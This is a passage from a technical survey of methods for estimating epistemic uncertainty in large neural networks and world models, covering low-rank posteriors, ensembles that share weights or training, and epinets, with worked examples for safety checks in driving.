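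The training-free method in this benchmark adds random noise to a trained adapter, using the largest noise level it finds that keeps accuracy on a familiar dataset within a tolerance. Like the tuned last-layer scales, this noise level may be wrong on unfamiliar data.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns a distribution over the adapters during fine-tuning. It was tested on dense models of up to 14 billion weights and on a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each input. The method improved log-likelihood while keeping accuracy competitive, and it improved ECE most when the test data differed from the training data. For small shifts, corrections applied after training remained effective. The method models each layer independently, and the paper leaves inputs other than text to future work. The results show that adapter posteriors are practical at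 this size, but they do not measure how much of a world model's epistemic uncertainty such posteriors retain.

### Which way a low-rank cut errs

Suppose a model has two independent weight directions and a prior precision of 1. The data add a curvature of 99 in the first direction and 3 in the second. The total curvatures are 100 and 4, so the correct variances are 0.01 and 0.25. A developer has room to store only one direction and picks the one with the higher curvature.

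Truncating the curvature matrix removes the second direction's curvature of 3 but leaves the prior precision of 1, so the variance in that direction becomes 1. Truncating the covariance matrix instead sets that variance to 0.

| Input gradient J | Correct variance | Curvature truncated | Covariance truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.26 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

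Each of these errors has a consistent sign. Data can only add curvature to the linearised model, so leaving out some of that curvature raises the predictive variance at any input or leaves it unchanged. Leaving out part of the covariance can only lower the variance or leave it unchanged.

The car must stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle, and the check uses β = 2. For an input with J = (0, 1), the correct σ is 0.5. If the model predicts a gap of 2.5 metres, the correct interval is 1.5 to 3.5 metres, so the check should reject the action. Truncating the covariance gives σ = 0, and the check accepts it. If the model predicts a gap of 3.5 metres, the correct interval starts at 2.5 metres, so the check should accept the action. Truncating the curvature gives σ = 1, which moves the start of the interval to 1.5 metres, and the check rejects a safe action.

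Overstating uncertainty makes the system less useful but doesn't invalidate a safety argument, whereas understating it does. However, updating only twenty directions out of a billion leaves almost all of them at prior variance, and the check may then refuse nearly every action. If engineers reduce β until the car moves, they lose the protection. The uncertainty is also overstated only relative to the full linearised posterior, which can itself be too narrow.

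Keeping the direction with the largest variance would have lost only 0.01 in this example. But a large network may have so many nearly flat directions that no 20 of them account for most of the variance. Laplace on LoRA makes both kinds of cut. It truncates the large curvature matrices, which tends to overstate the adapters' uncertainty, and it freezes W₀, which sets the uncertainty in W₀ to zero.

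### Choosing a method

The table compares the options for a billion-weight model made of layers with 4,096 inputs and outputs.

| Method | Extra storage | What it requires | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace on LoRA | A few MB | Adapter and fine-tuning data | Too low for gaps in pretraining |
| Rank-1 posterior | About 4 MB | Training with random r and s | Too low outside row and column scaling |
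| Subnetwork of 40,000 weights | 6.4 GB | Training data | Too low, unless the wider prior overcorrects |
| KFAC | About 8 GB | Training data | Either way |
| SWAG, 20 directions | 88 GB | Further training on the original data | Too low in most directions |
| Low-rank curvature, 20 directions | 80 GB | Training data | Too high |

1. If the model already has a LoRA adapter and the safety question concerns the adapted task, use Laplace on the adapter. Where the base model's ignorance matters, add a method that covers the base weights.
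2. If the training data are available along with about 80 GB, use low-rank curvature for a safety bound. With less than 10 GB, use a subnetwork or KFAC, and check the scale against a reference on a smaller model.
3. If only a sample of the training data is available, sum the curvature over that sample without scaling it up. The missing examples can only make the variance too large.
4. If no training data are available, none of the curvature methods apply. The training-free adapter method needs only a trained adapter and a familiar dataset, and its noise level should not serve as a bound.
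5. If the developer is still training the model, SWAG and rank-1 posteriors are also possible. Both are better suited to ranking predictions by uncertainty than to setting the width of a safety interval.

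## Training ensembles that share a trunk or a training history

Most of the posteriors above describe weights close to one trained network, while a deep ensemble trains every member from scratch. Several designs fall between the two, training multiple members that share most of their weights or most of their training to save compute. An error from the shared part is the same in every member, so it cannot be detected from their disagreement.

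The table lists the resources needed for five ensemble members for a billion-weight model with about sixty layers, each with 4,096 inputs and outputs. The figures are based on 1,000 predicted quantities, rank-8 adapters, and latent predictors with two hidden layers of 1,024 units.

| What each member has of its own | Extra weights | Full passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A linear output layer, or head | 16 million | 1 |
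| Row and column multipliers (BatchEnsemble) | 2.5 million | 5 |
| LoRA adapters | 20 million | 5 |
| All weights, after a shared first part of training (late branching) | 4 billion | 5 |
| A small predictor that reads the latent state | 31 million | 1 |

### Several heads on one trunk

In a multi-head ensemble, the members share a trunk, and each has its own head, a small set of final layers that turns the trunk's features into a prediction. Developers can train the trunk and heads together, or train the heads on a frozen trunk.

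Ensemble members that share a trunk cannot disagree about its features, so they fail under feature collapse, as a last-layer posterior does. If the trunk maps ice and wet asphalt to the same features, the heads agree equally closely on both.

With squared error and weight decay, linear heads on a shared trunk all have the same best solution. Heads trained to convergence on the same data therefore become identical, and their disagreement falls to zero even in directions the data never covered. Without weight decay, the heads keep their random starting values in those directions, so the initialisation determines the reported uncertainty there. For their disagreement to reflect the data, heads need several nonlinear layers or separate bootstrap samples.

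Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, tested an ensemble of last layers on a vision transformer with 87 million weights. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble with 16 members lowered the expected calibration error from 0.145 for a single network to 0.093, but accuracy fell from 76.6 to 73.4 per cent. They attribute the fall to the small number of trainable weights.

### Row and column multipliers

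*BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020) gives each member its own row and column vectors, which scale the rows and columns of a shared weight matrix W. The vectors are learned together with W, whereas a rank-1 posterior would draw them at random. Members can differ only in these scales. Four members added 10 per cent to the weights of a small image classifier, while three more full copies would have added 300 per cent. All members run as one large batch, so the arithmetic still grows with the number of members, but a GPU with spare capacity can do it in parallel.

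Wen and colleagues reported that BatchEnsemble's accuracy was close to that of independent networks. On CIFAR-100, a single network reached 78.3 per cent, BatchEnsemble 80.3 and four separate networks 81.0. They also found its members about as diverse as independent ones when training data were scarce. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement between members directly and concluded the opposite.

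Monte Carlo dropout is a common baseline that adds no weights to the network. Dropout switches off a random fraction p of a network's units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on at prediction time, run the network several times and treat the variation in its outputs as epistemic uncertainty. This needs one pass per sample, and every sample uses a thinned copy of the same trained network. The size of the variation depends directly on p. If a unit multiplies an input x by a weight w, dropout gives the product a variance of w²x² · p/(1 − p). For w = 2 and x = 1, that is 0.44 at p = 0.1 and 16 at p = 0.8. More data reduces this variance only if training changes the weights.

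Zamyatin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured their disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for an ensemble equals the mutual information defined earlier.

| Test images | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Heavily corrupted | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| House numbers, absent from training | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.010 |

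BatchEnsemble kept about 4–5 per cent of the deep ensemble's disagreement, and dropout kept about half. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the weights of different BatchEnsemble members had a cosine similarity close to 1, so the members were nearly identical.

Wen and colleagues used wider networks than Zamyatin and colleagues and trained them for up to 375 epochs rather than 75. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of the original gain came from the larger networks. Wen and colleagues did not report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so nobody knows whether the disagreement returns in wide networks. A developer with a BatchEnsemble world model can check by measuring how often the members' predictions differ on unfamiliar inputs.

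### LoRA ensembles

A LoRA ensemble freezes a pretrained network and trains a separate adapter BᵢAᵢ for each member i. Mühlematter and colleagues applied this method to the attention layers of vision transformers. Their sixteen-member ensemble had 1.12 times as many weights as one network and used 2.3 GB of memory for prediction, compared with 22 GB for sixteen full networks. Training was no faster, because every member still processed every image. An epoch took 1,832 seconds for the LoRA ensemble and 1,824 seconds for sixteen fully fine-tuned networks.

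The members cannot disagree where their predictions depend only on the shared pretrained weights and the adapters change nothing. If the pretraining data contained no ice, all members start with the same wrong predictions about it, and only the fine-tuning data can make those predictions differ.

Freezing the shared weights seems necessary for this design. When Mühlematter and colleagues also trained the backbone on iNaturalist, a set of 675,000 photographs of plants and animals, accuracy fell from 49.3 to 44.0 per cent and the calibration error rose from 0.045 to 0.249. They hypothesise that the shared weights absorb the differences between the adapters, so the members collapse into one network. They saw similar behaviour in BatchEnsemble, which also trains shared and individual weights together.

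### Branching late from one checkpoint

Late branching shares training time instead of weights. The developer trains one network part of the way, copies it, and continues training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Every weight in every copy stays trainable, but the members' predictions cannot differ on anything the shared training has permanently fixed.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much spread this costs in their byte-level language models.

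1. They trained a parent model on educational web text, with a final budget of T = 200 bytes per parameter.
2. They saved the parent after b = 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes per parameter, which is 0.5, 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 per cent of the run.
3. From each saved point they trained a branch on the same remaining data in a different order.
4. They divided the spread between parent and branch by the spread between two models with different starting weights and data orders.

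The share of the independent spread that branching loses follows

share lost ≈ 0.857 · (b/T)^0.445.

The exponent is close to one half, so the loss rises steeply at first, and sharing an eighth of the run loses about a third of the spread. Branches from the 0.5 per cent point kept 90 per cent or more of the spread at nearly every size, although they started from the same weights as the parent and differed only in data order. Changing the data order early enough therefore produces almost as much disagreement as a completely separate run.

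The table shows the developer's tradeoff between compute and spread if the law for pairs also holds for five members. Training five members that share a fraction f of the run takes the compute of f + 5(1 − f) full runs. Spread behaves like a variance, so the last column gives the square root of the spread that remains.

| Share of training before branching | Training runs | Spread lost | Standard deviation kept |
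|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 12.5% | 4.5 | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 3 | 63% | 61% |
| 62.5% | 2.5 | 70% | 55% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 82% | 43% |

The figure for 90 per cent extrapolates beyond the latest measured branch and is probably too favourable. At 100 per cent the members are identical, so the loss must be total, but the formula gives a loss of only 86 per cent. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also lowered the learning rate during the last fifth of the run, so a branch at 90 per cent would start when the weights were already moving less.

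Training five networks that branch halfway takes as much compute as training three independent ones. For roughly Gaussian predictions, the standard deviation of five members has a relative error of about 35 per cent, against 50 per cent for three. But the branched networks' estimate starts out 39 per cent too small, and they need five passes per prediction instead of three. Late branching is therefore the better choice only if the developer can correct the shortfall. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest dividing the measured spread by the remaining share that the law predicts, but they have not validated this. When that share is small, any error in it has a larger effect. If a branch at 90 per cent kept 10 per cent of the spread instead of the predicted 18, the corrected variance would still be 45 per cent too low. The correction also assumes that branching removes the same share of the spread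 on every input, but it may remove more than average on a road surface that the networks learned badly during shared training.

The loss may be milder in larger models. For the branch at 62.5 per cent, the share kept on held-out text rose from 25 per cent at 2.7 million parameters to 38 per cent at 170 million. That trend is based on one parent and one branch at each size.

### Adapters and diversity penalties after branching

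Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then froze each parent 62.5 per cent of the way through training and trained two LoRA adapters on the remaining data, with different seeds and data orders. The adapters' spread was a further two to four times smaller than that of full-parameter branches from the same checkpoint. On held-out text, the adapters' spread was between 9 and 18 per cent of the independent spread.

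A higher rank improved each adapter's predictions but did not reliably restore the disagreement. Even adapters whose rank was half the layer width kept less than half of the full branch's spread. The adapters also used a fresh optimiser and a different learning rate, so low rank may not be the only cause of the reduced spread. The result is still relevant to SWAG, which builds its covariance from the final part of one training run.

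To force the members apart, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained the branch on its ordinary loss minus a reward for disagreeing with the parent. At full strength, the reward multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7 across four model sizes. The members' average loss also rose, which cancelled 93 to 106 per cent of the added spread. At the smallest size, the spread grew from 0.0075 to 0.0204 bits per byte, while independent training reached a spread of 0.0303 with no loss of accuracy.

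The failure matters more for safety than for accuracy. The reward applies in every context, even where the parent is already right, so some of the added disagreement comes from a worse branch rather than from missing knowledge. A planner that treats this disagreement as a warning would avoid harmless actions and be no safer on ice.

### A contrary result for LoRA ensembles

Mühlematter and colleagues found that the members of a LoRA ensemble were more diverse than those of what they call an explicit ensemble. On photographs of skin lesions, the LoRA members disagreed more often about the class, and their weights were less similar. On CIFAR-100, the LoRA ensemble was also more accurate (82.5 per cent against 79.8) and had a lower calibration error (0.035 against 0.100).

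Most of the conflict comes from using the explicit ensemble as the reference. Its sixteen members all started from the same pretrained backbone and then trained every weight on the new task. Under the branching law, this is a late-branched ensemble, which may already have lost most of the spread that separate pretraining would give. A LoRA ensemble can have more spread than this reference and still have far less than an independent ensemble. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues themselves point out this difference in baselines.

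This explanation is incomplete, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that LoRA pairs were less diverse than full-parameter branches. Two differences from the method of Mühlematter and colleagues could account for the reversal. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues started their adapters with B = 0, so both members began with identical predictions, while Mühlematter and colleagues started A and B at random values. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also continued the pretraining task, at which the parent was already good, whereas Mühlematter and colleagues trained the members on new classes.

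Developers can make an ensemble's adapters more diverse by starting them from larger random values, but ordinary tests barely constrain this choice. When Mühlematter and colleagues raised the size of the initial values from 12 to 40 in their units, the diversity of the adapter weights rose from 0.184 to 0.511, but the negative log-likelihood changed only from 0.345 to 0.344. If the spread of the predictions follows that of the weights, developers cannot tell from familiar data which setting gives the predictions the right spread.

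Their calibration results are also weak evidence about disagreement. A single network with one adapter had a calibration error of 0.014 on CIFAR-100, lower than the whole ensemble's, so the adapter accounted for most of the improvement. The test on unfamiliar images scored each image by its highest class probability, which does not measure disagreement between members.

### Small predictors on a latent state

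When a world model has a latent state, an ensemble can require little more than extra heads. The developer trains the world model as usual, along with several small networks that each predict what comes next from the latent state and an action.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced a widely known version, Plan2Explore. Five networks with two hidden layers each receive the latent state s_t and the action a_t, and predict h_{t+1}, the encoder's compressed version of the next image. Their disagreement is the variance of the five predictions μ_k around their mean μ′:

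D(s_t, a_t) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_k (μ_k − μ′)², with K = 5.

The networks train with squared error, so given enough data, randomness in the outcomes doesn't make them disagree. Suppose a van is equally likely to turn left or right, and the encoder represents left as −1 and right as +1. With enough data, all five predictors learn the average, 0, and therefore agree, although each real outcome is 1 away from their prediction. On a surface missing from the data, no training examples lead them to the same answer, so D stays high.

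Sekar and colleagues used D as the reward for an exploring agent, which planned to reach states where the predictors would disagree. On 20 simulated control tasks learned from images, agents trained this way nearly matched an agent that had seen the task's rewards throughout. This tests whether D is larger in states worth visiting, but not whether its scale is correct.

The five predictors all read the same latent state, so they cannot disagree about it. If the encoder misses a half-hidden obstacle, all five start from a scene without it. They are also separate from the transition network that generates the world model's rollouts, so D measures the predictors' uncertainty and does not change when only the transition network makes a mistake.

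*Simulus* (2025) uses four prediction heads for the next observation and blocks their gradients from reaching the rest of the model, so the heads don't alter the features they share. In *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (2020), each member has its own transition, reward and value networks, which takes more computation. The members can follow different paths through the latent space over many steps because each one carries its own prediction forward.

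*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement among lightweight predictors to reward exploration and to filter out imagined rollouts that look unreliable before the policy learns from them. Its policies earned higher reward than those of earlier methods on a driving simulator, robot control, Atari games and a maze that tests memory. However, the filter depends on disagreement rising when a rollout goes wrong, and Berger and colleagues found that in Dreamer-type models disagreement can fall instead.

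### A shared trunk in a legged-robot model

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) tested a shared-trunk ensemble in a world model of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. The data were about 6 million simulated transitions, each with 45 measurements and 12 actions. The trunk is a gated recurrent unit, a network that carries a memory from step to step. Five heads each predict a mean and a variance for the next state. During the warm-up phase, each head learned from its own bootstrap sample.

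Such models usually learn from rollouts of fixed length, which waste compute early in training, when the later steps are mostly wrong. Zymla and colleagues stop each rollout once the heads disagree too much:

1. Train for 50 iterations on single steps, then for 10 on full 32-step rollouts.
2. Record the variance across the heads' means two steps ahead, and take its median over the last 10 warm-up iterations. Averaged over at least three runs, this gave a threshold of 0.081 in normalised units.
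3. From then on, end a batch's rollout at the first step, from the fourth onwards, where the average variance reaches the threshold.
4. Train only on the steps before the stop.

Prediction errors in the table are in normalised units. The compute column gives the number of rollout steps relative to a model trained on 32-step rollouts. For the 8-step and adaptive versions, it counts the steps needed to reach that model's accuracy.

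| Training scheme | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 100% |
| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 34% |
| Stop on disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 28% |

Stopping on disagreement saved 72 per cent of the rollout steps, compared with 66 per cent for always using 8 steps. The adaptive scheme's clearer advantage is its lower error over 160 steps, which matters because policies often learn from long imagined rollouts.

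Monte Carlo dropout, with ten passes per step, worked less well under the same rule. Rollouts stayed at the minimum of four steps throughout training at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.4, and grew longer only at 0.8. Even at 0.8, the model was less accurate than the ensemble for the same compute. The recorded threshold rose from 0.083 at a rate of 0.1 to 0.385 at 0.8, so the uncertainty estimate depended heavily on the hand-chosen dropout rate.

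Zymla and colleagues recorded the rollout lengths from an adaptive run and replayed them in a new run that did not use the uncertainty estimates. The new model was equally accurate at every horizon, to within the variation between seeds. The saving therefore came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them on a good schedule, and it does not show that the heads measured uncertainty accurately. The heads made it possible to find that schedule without manual tuning, which requires only that their average disagreement falls as the model improves.

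They also trained policies for simulated walking with a penalty on uncertain predictions. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between the reward the model predicted and the reward in the simulator, but it also lowered the predicted reward. The adaptive and fixed-length models did not produce clearly different policies.

Zymla and colleagues describe the threshold as a heuristic without a coverage guarantee. They did not run the policies on a physical robot or compare the heads with five separately trained models. Training those models should be feasible with 45 measurements per state, and the ratio of the two ensembles' variances at each forecast step would show how much disagreement the shared trunk removes.

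## Adding an epinet to a pretrained model

An epinet is a small network that takes the trunk's features and a random input, so it can produce as many different predictions as the user wants, whereas five heads on a frozen trunk give only five. Osband and colleagues designed it to be added to a model that is already trained. On image classification, they reported better joint predictions than those of an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer weights than two of those networks have.

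### A network with a random extra input

An epistemic neural network computes f(x, z), where x is the usual input and z, the epistemic index, is a random input drawn from a fixed distribution such as a standard Gaussian. If the prediction varies a lot with z for a fixed x, this variation indicates uncertainty that more data could reduce.

For a classifier, the joint probability of several labels is

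P̂(y₁, …, y_τ) = ∫ Πₜ softmax(f(xₜ, z))_{yₜ} P_Z(dz),

where softmax turns the network's scores into probabilities and P_Z is the distribution of z. This is the earlier formula for an ensemble's joint prediction, with draws of z in place of the members. In the rabbit-or-duck example, a network that expects people to agree, but doesn't know on which label, could answer "rabbit" when z is positive and "duck" when z is negative.

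Methods from earlier sections fit this form too.

| Method | Index z | f(x, z) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of K networks | A whole number from 1 to K | The prediction of network number z |
| Last-layer posterior | A Gaussian vector | φ(x) · (ŵ + Σ^½ z), with ŵ the trained weights |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A random choice of units to switch off | The prediction of the thinned network |

Osband and colleagues prove that this form can express every Bayesian neural network, which they define as a base network together with a distribution over its weights. They construct a function that turns a random z into weights with that distribution, then run the base network with those weights.

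Some epistemic networks cannot be reproduced by any distribution over the base network's weights. Take the base network f(x) = θx, a line through the origin, and the epistemic network θx + bz. At x = 0 the base network predicts 0 for every θ, while the epistemic network predicts bz. This extra freedom lets a small network express uncertainty about a large one without changing the large one's weights, but it also makes the direction of the error harder to know. Freezing weights in a linearised posterior can only lower the variance, whereas an epinet's variation with z doesn't have to follow from Bayes' rule and could overstate or understate it.

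### The parts of an epinet

The full prediction is a sum of three terms:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ_L(φ(x), z) + σ_P(φ(x), z).

The base output μ(x) is the pretrained model's ordinary prediction. In the designs Osband and colleagues used, the other two terms are zero when z = 0, so the developer can always recover the original model.

The epinet's input includes features φ(x), which are activations from the base network, usually its last hidden layer. Training treats these features as constants (a stopped gradient). This makes no difference if the base network is frozen, but if the two networks are trained together, it prevents the epinet from changing the features it receives. Osband and colleagues found that models trained with a stopped gradient performed more reliably on new data.

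The learnable part, σ_L, is a small network that takes φ(x) and z as input. It computes a matrix with one row for each component of z and one column for each predicted quantity, then multiplies this matrix by z to produce its output. This output typically starts close to zero.

The **prior network** σ_P has fixed random weights, an approach Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed in 2018 as randomised prior functions. Before training, all the variation with z comes from this network. During training, the learnable part comes to cancel this variation wherever there are data. Suppose the prior network adds 2z metres to the stopping distance on dry asphalt and 12z on ice. After many drives on asphalt, the learnable part might contribute −1.9z there, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the training data never included features similar to those on ice, and the learnable part therefore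 contributes almost nothing there, the standard deviation stays at about 12 metres.

The designer chooses the index dimension D_Z, which is the number of components in z, and the prior scale α, which multiplies the prior network's output.

Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and run them through the base network once.
2. Draw a few values of z, and use the same values for every example in the batch.
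3. Compute the ordinary loss for each example under each z, and average.
4. Update the learnable part.

### Why a loss on single labels can give joint predictions

This training procedure scores each label separately. Dependence between labels arises because each z must fit all the training examples with one function, and the prior network keeps the functions for different z apart where the data allow it.

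A model with a single weight shows how this can match Bayesian inference exactly. Let the prior variance and the noise variance both be 1, and let the training data be three examples at x = 1. The exact posterior variance is 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25. The epinet version gives each example i a fixed random vector c_i of length 1, with as many components as z, and minimises

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, z) − yᵢ − cᵢ · z)²

plus a penalty on the weights, averaged over z. For any one z, this is a regression in which every target has shifted slightly, and the prior network shifts the starting assumption too. The fitted weight then varies with z along the vector (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + p)/4, where p is the random unit vector of the prior network. If the four vectors are perpendicular, its squared length is 4/16 = 0.25, which is the correct variance.

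Random vectors are only nearly perpendicular, but they get closer to perpendicular as their dimension grows. This is the main idea behind Osband and colleagues' theorem that the epinet's predictions approach the exact posterior as D_Z increases. In the example, the overlaps between random vectors cause a relative error in the variance of about 43 per cent with 8 index components and 22 per cent with 30.

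The theorem requires a linear base network, a linear epinet, Gaussian noise of known size, a Gaussian prior and an exact minimum of the loss. Osband and colleagues call it a sanity check. The theorem gives no guarantee for a deep network, where the learnable part could cancel the prior network on unfamiliar inputs because of how it generalises.

The shifts cᵢ · z are also needed when the data are noisy, because the plain loss treats every target as exact. Without them, the fitted weight in the example varies only through the term p/4, so its variance is 1/16 instead of 1/4. With 99 examples, the variance is 1/10,000 instead of 1/100, so the reported standard deviation is ten times too small.

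For classification, Osband and colleagues describe a bootstrap variant that trains on example i only if cᵢ · z exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, each z trains on a random half of the data. They used the plain loss in their main experiments because image benchmarks almost always give identical images the same label. In road traffic, identical situations can lead to different outcomes, so an epinet for a driving model would need the shifts or the bootstrap.

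### The ImageNet experiment

Osband and colleagues first trained ResNet classifiers with 50, 101, 152 and 200 layers on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also trained 100 separate ResNet-50 networks and formed ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 members.

They then froze each ResNet and added an epinet with a 30-component index z and a learnable part with one hidden layer of 50 units. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, the learnable part has about 1.6 million weights, compared with roughly 25 million in the ResNet. The prior network combined a random copy of the learnable part with 30 tiny convolutional networks that took the image as input. They trained the epinet with five values of z per step for 9 passes over the data, a tenth as many as the ResNets needed. They averaged predictions over 1,000 values of z.

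The epinet barely changed the ResNets' classification error or marginal log-loss, but it lowered the joint log-loss far below that of the 100-member ensemble. Verma, Tran and colleagues, who also tested the method (see below), report that it cut the plain ResNet's joint loss by more than half. Processing the 1,000 index samples took less than half of the total arithmetic because the ResNet ran only once per image. Tuned versions of dropout, SNGP and two other single-model methods also had higher joint losses than the epinet. Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were similar.

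The gain is large partly because each batch contained ten inputs drawn from only two images. Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.9 on a single image. Its joint loss is 9 if it treats the ten labels as independent, but about 1.8 if it treats repeats of an image as certain to share a label. A method can therefore improve a lot by predicting that repeats match, even if its uncertainty is no higher on the images it has learned least about. One competing method, a loss function designed for noisy labels, came close to the 100-member ensemble, and Osband and colleagues point out that its formula is a special case of an epinet. The experiment is good evidence that epinets represent dependence between labels with little compute, but much weaker evidence of how well they rank inputs by how little the model has learned about them.

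### Tests on shifted images

*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) tests the same trained epinets on three altered versions of ImageNet and compares them with the ResNets and with ensembles of up to 30 members.

ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. The epinet classified fewer than 10 per cent of them correctly, about the same as its base network, but its joint loss was much lower than that of the ensembles. These results are compatible because the epinet can predict different wrong labels for different values of z, which correctly indicates uncertainty without identifying the right label.

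ImageNet-C applies 16 types of corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity. The epinet again had a much lower joint loss, but its classification error and marginal loss were no better than the base network's.

On ImageNet-O, whose images belong to none of the training classes, the epinet separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones only slightly better than chance, and the other models did worse. Lu and colleagues scored each image by its highest class probability after averaging over z, so they did not test whether predictions vary more with z on unfamiliar images. A safety check would use that variation, so it is still unclear whether an epinet can detect unfamiliar images.

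Temperature tuning on familiar data also transferred badly. In the original experiment, dividing the scores by a temperature below 1 greatly improved the epinet's joint loss on ImageNet. Lu and colleagues found that, with the same temperature, all models performed worse on ImageNet-A, and the ResNets and epinets also performed worse on ImageNet-C. They conclude that epinets are "far from the complete solution" and suggest that the model needs a stronger prior, for example from altered copies of the training images.

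### Language models and reward models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2022) uses an epinet to choose training examples for BERT, a language model with just over 100 million parameters. The epinet has two hidden layers of 50 units and is added to BERT's final hidden layer. At each step, training uses the four of 40 candidate examples whose predictions vary most with z.

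Selecting training examples by the epinet's uncertainty matched a carefully tuned baseline while using half as many labels, averaged over eight classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark. An epinet trained on randomly chosen examples did much worse, so the gain came from the selection and not from the extra weights. Ensembles and dropout also reduced the number of labels needed, but required more computation. The selection uses only the order of the uncertainties, so the experiment does not test whether their magnitudes are accurate.

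Scale matters more when an agent makes decisions by sampling, as in the wheel bandit. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one plausible model of its environment and picks the best action under that model. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, report that an epinet matched the performance of large ensembles in Thompson sampling with orders of magnitude less computation.

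The same research group later worked on reward models, which predict which of two answers a person will prefer. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used an epistemic neural network to choose which pairs of answers to show to raters. They reached high performance with far fewer queries and found that the quality of the uncertainty estimates was critical.

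*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) extended this to Gemma, Google's 9-billion-parameter language model. The reward model has 100 small heads, each paired with a fixed random prior network, and z selects the head. This is an epistemic neural network with prior functions, but it is closer to the multi-head ensembles of the previous section than to an epinet. The extra heads increase the number of weights by well under 5 per cent. For each prompt, the method generates 16 answers and selects for comparison the two whose preference probability varies most across the heads.

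With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched a standard approach that used 200,000. Part of that gain came from updating the models continuously, which helped even without the uncertainty estimates. A larger model simulated the human raters. The paper's claim of a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues measured how often the simulated raters preferred the resulting answers, but not whether the uncertainty estimates were accurate. They also did not compare the heads with an epinet, so the experiment does not show which design works better at this size.

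### Tests by other researchers

Most of the evidence so far comes from the epinet's inventors. In independent work at Georgia Tech, Verma, Tran and colleagues (2023) added an epinet to Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, in *Reducing LLM Hallucinations using Epistemic Neural Networks*. They trained the epinet to predict the next token and combined it with DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of a model's late and early layers. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

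| Model | One correct answer | Several correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.285 | 0.434 |
| Llama-2 with DoLa | 0.312 | 0.621 |
| With epinet, after 1 epoch | 0.313 | 0.611 |
| With epinet, after 50 epochs | 0.251 | 0.481 |
| With epinet, after 100 epochs | 0.273 | 0.385 |

The epinet did not help, and longer training mostly lowered the scores. Verma and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since they trained about 22 million weights on only 67,000 tokens from 600 paragraphs. Their stopping rule supports this. They trained until the loss fell below 0.1 nats per token, which an epinet can only reach by memorising, because the randomness of text alone contributes roughly 0.3 nats per byte and a token usually covers several bytes.

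The test is also a poor match for the method's claims. Osband and colleagues did not find that epinets made individual predictions more accurate, and Verma and colleagues did not report a joint loss. The result from Verma and colleagues is therefore more evidence that a small add-on can easily damage a large model than a failed replication of the ImageNet result.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 have applied epinets to new problems. *E-PINNs* (2025) adds one to networks that learn to satisfy the equations of physics. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) uses one to guide exploration in generative flow networks, the samplers that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed for inference over world models. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to sample estimates of an action's long-term reward, and *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning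 for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) uses one to select training examples, much as in the GLUE experiment. These applications show that other researchers find the design practical, but replicating the main claim would require comparing an epinet with dozens of independently trained networks.

### Frozen features and a hand-set scale

The epinet's learnable part takes the frozen model's features as input, so it has the same problem with feature collapse as a last-layer posterior. The convolutional prior networks in the ImageNet design offer some protection because they receive the original image.

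Suppose the trunk gives wet asphalt and ice the same features. A prior network that takes the image as input might add 0.8z on wet asphalt and 1.9z on ice. After training on wet roads, the learnable part adds −0.8z for the shared features, so it adds −0.8z on ice too. The total on ice is 1.1z, so the epinet's output there is still uncertain.

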